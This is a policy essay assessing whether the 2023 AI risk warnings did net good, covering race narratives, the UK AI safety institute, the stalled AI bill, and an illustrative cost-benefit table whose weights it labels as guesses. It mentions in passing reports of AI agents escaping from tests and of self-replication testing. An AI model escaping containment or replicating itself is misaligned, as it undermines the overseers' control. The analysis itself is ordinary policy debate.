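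Commercial success explains the acceleration better. Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, two months before the letter, and had built the company a supercomputer years earlier. The letter described an "out-of-control race" that was already under way. Investors could see how many people were using ChatGPT. A warning about extinction might have convinced some of them that the technology was powerful, but it also gave them a reason to expect regulation.

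Publicity may still have helped companies justify very large projects. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that stories about AGI, including frightening ones, encourage aggressive investment and help private companies shape policy in their own favour. Its example is Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project that President Trump endorsed. This is a plausible account of how people sell such projects. But Stargate's backers announced it more than two years after ChatGPT's release, when they had a great deal of evidence about demand, so fear of AGI was at most a supporting argument.

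### Did the warnings start a race between governments?

Governments may have been more susceptible than investors, because they had less commercial evidence to go on. According to *Keep the Future Human* (2023), when some military and security leaders privately discuss a powerful and catastrophically risky technology, they ask "how do we get this first?" Outsiders can't check these private discussions, but some public documents have the same tone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) cites a US congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title.

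Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify company leaders and some politicians as the main advocates of the race, and these are mostly not the people who wrote the letters. OpenAI, for example, has argued that rules on copyrighted material would damage America's chances against China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a critic who says that the story of an American race with China "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". The critic argues that the real race is between companies based mainly in the United States, and that many of those who talk about China stand to gain from investment or looser rules.

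*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds that policymakers and companies have used the idea of an AI arms race to resist regulation since 2022, before the letters appeared. The warnings therefore did not start the talk of a race, though they may have strengthened it. Amodei, for example, has both warned about the dangers of AGI and argued that democracies need to develop it before authoritarian states do.

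*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that if the story of an AI race takes hold, China may feel compelled to race, whether or not it is racing now. A race could also make later warnings less useful. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* describes two competing labs that each have private evidence about danger. If each suspects the other of exaggerating, even compelling evidence may fail to make them act together.

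That result supports having governments test AI models. A public institute has no competing product, so companies have less reason to suspect it of exaggerating a risk to slow a rival. Some suspicion may remain, since governments are rivals too. The warnings of 2023 may have made the AI race a little worse, but they also helped create a more credible source of evidence about it.

### Would the institutes exist without the warnings?

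Ciaran Martin, a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre, defends the 2023 campaign in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He concedes that the Bletchley Declaration and the agreement with the companies were thin on detail, but argues that the summit "moved the world forward on AI safety". Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing three years later, think the British institute looks like an increasingly good bet. They credit both the institute and the summit for a testing and assurance industry that adds more than £1 billion a year to the British economy, though the industry would surely have had some customers without either.

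Britain could have arrived at a testing body by other routes. ChatGPT would still have worried ministers, and the country already had an agency for cyber defence. ITPro's *The UK government's AI goals are being stifled by 'apocalyptic concerns'* reports that a House of Lords committee thought the government's fears for human existence were exaggerated and wanted more attention to nearer dangers, such as cyberattacks and child sexual exploitation material. The institute now works on both. A commenter on *The AI people have been right a lot* thinks Australia might also have decided to create an institute without the AI safety movement, since its government mostly talked about deepfake pornography and jobs when it discussed one.

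Public incidents would probably have put any government without AI testers under heavy pressure to hire some by 2026. The October Budget gave the British institute £120 million after months of concern about AI agents escaping from tests. The Budget's total for AI testing and cyber defence was £500 million, according to 10 Downing Street.

The 2023 warnings therefore seem to have led to a head start of up to three years and a research agenda that a cyber agency would have been unlikely to choose. The tests of self-replication, the grants for alignment research and the International AI Safety Report all come from that year's concerns. The head start has practical value because the British institute had already been testing unreleased models for two years when a model first completed The Last Ones, in April 2026.

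### Did the institutes take the place of a law?

Some critics accept that the institutes are useful but think they gave governments an excuse not to legislate. The Ada Lovelace Institute set out the basis for this criticism in May 2024, under the heading "Testing without teeth". It compared the voluntary system to one in which manufacturers write the standards for testing their own new drugs and the regulator cannot refuse approval. It wanted the British institute and other regulators to have the power to block unsafe models and products.

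The history of the British AI bill is the main evidence that voluntary testing displaced a law:

- **August 2023:** the Commons science committee asks for "a tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the next session of Parliament.
- **7 November 2023:** the King's Speech, in which the government lists the laws it plans, includes no AI bill. The institute is five days old (Wired-GOV's *Lack of AI-specific legislation in King's Speech risks UK ambitions* (2023)).
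- **July 2024:** the new Labour government, which had promised binding rules in its manifesto, says it will "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, repeats the commitment nine days later (PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high* (2025)).
- **January 2025:** ministers promise to consult on their proposals shortly.
- **Spring 2026:** some 20 months after the first promise, there is still no bill and no consultation (Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech*).
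- **13 May 2026:** the next King's Speech also leaves out an AI bill, as Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, points out.
- **October 2026:** the government plans only "tweaks" to legislation as part of a package on AI security (Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*).
- **30 November 2026:** Andy Burnham promises to pass a cyber security bill for essential services, data centres and IT providers. The 10 Downing Street announcement mentions no bill for frontier AI developers.

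The clearest sign of voluntary access substituting for legislation came in July 2026. According to eWEEK, AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, and noted that the institute already received recent models before release. That comes close to using voluntary access as a reason to delay legislation.

The delay had other causes too. Centre Think Tank's *AI leadership requires legislation* (2025) links it to Trump's return to office, which made ministers wary of adopting rules that might soon conflict with American priorities. British governments had also preferred to rely on existing regulators since before the institute opened. Copyright was a further complication, and ministers rejected AI rules that the House of Lords tried to add to a data bill, including a duty to disclose the use of copyrighted works. In 2024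 the Ada Lovelace Institute observed that most governments outside the EU and China had chosen not to pass binding rules for advanced AI. Most of those governments had no safety institute, so countries can avoid legislating without one.

Defenders of the institutes reply that a law needs people who understand the technology. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee agrees that AI safety cannot be managed unless the government assembles the right skills. In 2024 Greg Clark, then chair of the science committee, worried that British regulators were "under-resourced compared to the finance that major developers can command", Computer Weekly reported. If Parliament had passed a law in 2023, officials would have had to set limits on dangerous capabilities before any government had much experience of measuring them.

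This reply justifies some delay, but only for the parts of a law that depend on testing. The committee lists ten gaps in British protections, and better tests would not close several of them, such as unclear liability and weak protection for whistleblowers. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that former employees told the MPs about contracts and financial pressures that discourage staff from raising concerns. Ministers could have addressed that in 2024 without any evaluations. The institutes therefore probably share some responsibility for Britain's lack of a law, but less than American politics and the government's own preferences.

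### A thousand dollars to one

Critics of the institutes often point to how little they spend beside the industry they test. If October's extra money covers the same four years as its main settlement, the British institute has £360 million, or about $480 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Stargate's backers also planned to spend their $500 billion over four years:

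$500 billion ÷ $480 million ≈ 1,000

Stargate would thus cost about a thousand times as much as the British institute, which Business Standard calls the best-funded government body of its kind. It would cost 12,500 times as much as the US centre, which receives $10 million a year from Congress. Stargate is only part of the industry's capital spending, so the full gap would be wider, although companies often spend less than they announce.

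The ratio shows that the institutes cannot outbid companies for staff or computing power, but it is weak evidence of whether they are worth having. Testing a product costs far less than building the factory that makes it, and a data centre ten times larger would not make the tests ten times as expensive.

The ratio also doesn't show how much of the spending the 2023 warnings caused. If they caused 0.1% of Stargate, that would be $500 million, slightly more than the British institute's four-year budget. If they caused none of it, Stargate's size is irrelevant to whether the attention was worthwhile.

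Extra investment does not necessarily increase harm. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI closer, but it can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. In the same model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts spending towards speed and raises the risk, which suggests that the number of competitors can matter more than the amount of money.

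Other safety bodies are a better comparison than data centres. The Ada Lovelace Institute estimates that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year to run. The British institute's budget is somewhat smaller, but unlike a regulator it does not have to issue licences or enforce rules. By that standard its funding is adequate for a testing body, while the American centre's is very small.

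### An illustrative account

Numbers make the argument easier to examine. **Every weight and share below is a guess**, used to show how the conclusion depends on its assumptions, and nobody has measured any of them.

This section scores everything the institutes had achieved by December 2026 as 100 points, divided among six kinds of output. Each percentage is an estimate of how much of that output would not exist today without the attention of 2023.

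| Output | Points | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws that developers repaired after government tests | 30 | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Published evaluations and warnings to officials | 25 | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Specialist staff inside government | 15 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| Inspect and other testing software | 10 | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Research grants | 5 | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| International work and guidance | 15 | 40% | 80% | 90% |
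| **Points that depended on the attention** | **100** | **20** | **50** | **75** |

The repairs have the lowest shares because developers did a lot of testing themselves and could have hired more private testers. International work has the highest share because the network and the International AI Safety Report grew directly out of the Bletchley summit.

To weigh the downside, we need to estimate how far AI development is ahead of where it would otherwise be. Suppose investment and rivalry since ChatGPT have brought today's models forward by 24 months. The percentages here are the shares of those 24 months that depended on the 2023 warnings.

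| Source of acceleration | Months | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial investment | 20 | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| Rivalry between governments | 4 | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| **Months that depended on the attention** | **24** | **0.4** | **1** | **4** |

The shares for investment are small because Microsoft's money and ChatGPT's users came before the letters. Those for government rivalry are larger because the warnings were aimed at governments. The net value is then

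net value = points gained − (months of acceleration × cost of one month)

Suppose each month of acceleration does 25 points of harm, by leaving less time for safety research and for defenders to prepare. Four months would then cancel everything the institutes have achieved. The results are:

| | Low acceleration | Middle acceleration | High acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low gain** | +10 | −5 | −80 |
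| **Middle gain** | +40 | +25 | −50 |
| **High gain** | +65 | +50 | −25 |

Five of the nine results are positive, but the combinations are not equally likely, so the probability of a positive result is not simply five in nine. The evidence about timing favours low or middle acceleration, and the head start of up to three years favours at least a middle gain. Those assumptions give results between +25 and +65.

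### What would change the sign?

The answer depends on how much the 2023 warnings sped up AI. With the middle estimate of the gain from the institutes' capacity, the net effect is negative if the warnings brought AI forward by more than two months. If they brought it forward by four months, even the highest estimate of the gain does not offset the harm. Evidence that a government launched a major AI programme because of the warnings would therefore matter more than almost any new information about the institutes' own work.

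*The harm of one month.* In the middle case, the harm equals the good when a month of acceleration does 50 points of harm, half the good the institutes have done. Someone who thinks that AI could soon escape human control, and that researchers need every month to prevent it, might well choose a higher figure. So the people who were most worried in 2023 have the most reason to regret a campaign that sped up AI development even slightly.

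Someone who expects AI to be mainly beneficial would count this acceleration as a benefit, which would make every result in the table positive. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee uses OECD estimates to calculate that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output. Getting that a month earlier would be worth up to about £3 billion, nearly 50 times the institute's current annual budget. However, the committee adds that these gains depend on people trusting AI, and that recent incidents have damaged that trust.

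Warnings persuasive enough to change ministers' minds may also have changed the minds of investors and generals. Pairing the two effects low with low, middle with middle and high with high gives +10, +25 and −25, so the most influential campaign has the worst result. But a campaign could easily have affected ministers more, because ministers in 2023 relied heavily on experts, while investors could look at sales and usage.

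The table leaves out the possibility that the institute took the place of a law. Suppose a British law would have been worth 50 points by now and there is a 50% chance that the institute's existence prevented it. The expected loss is then 25 points, which reduces the middle result to zero. A 20% chance seems more reasonable given the other explanations for the delay, and the expected loss would then be ten points. If the institute's evidence eventually leads to a better law, that would offset some of the loss.

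The 100 points cover only the record to December 2026. The gain would grow if the institutes' tests helped prevent a serious attack in 2027, and it would stop growing if a government closed the institutes or cut off their access to models. Closing them would not undo any acceleration that the 2023 warnings had already caused.
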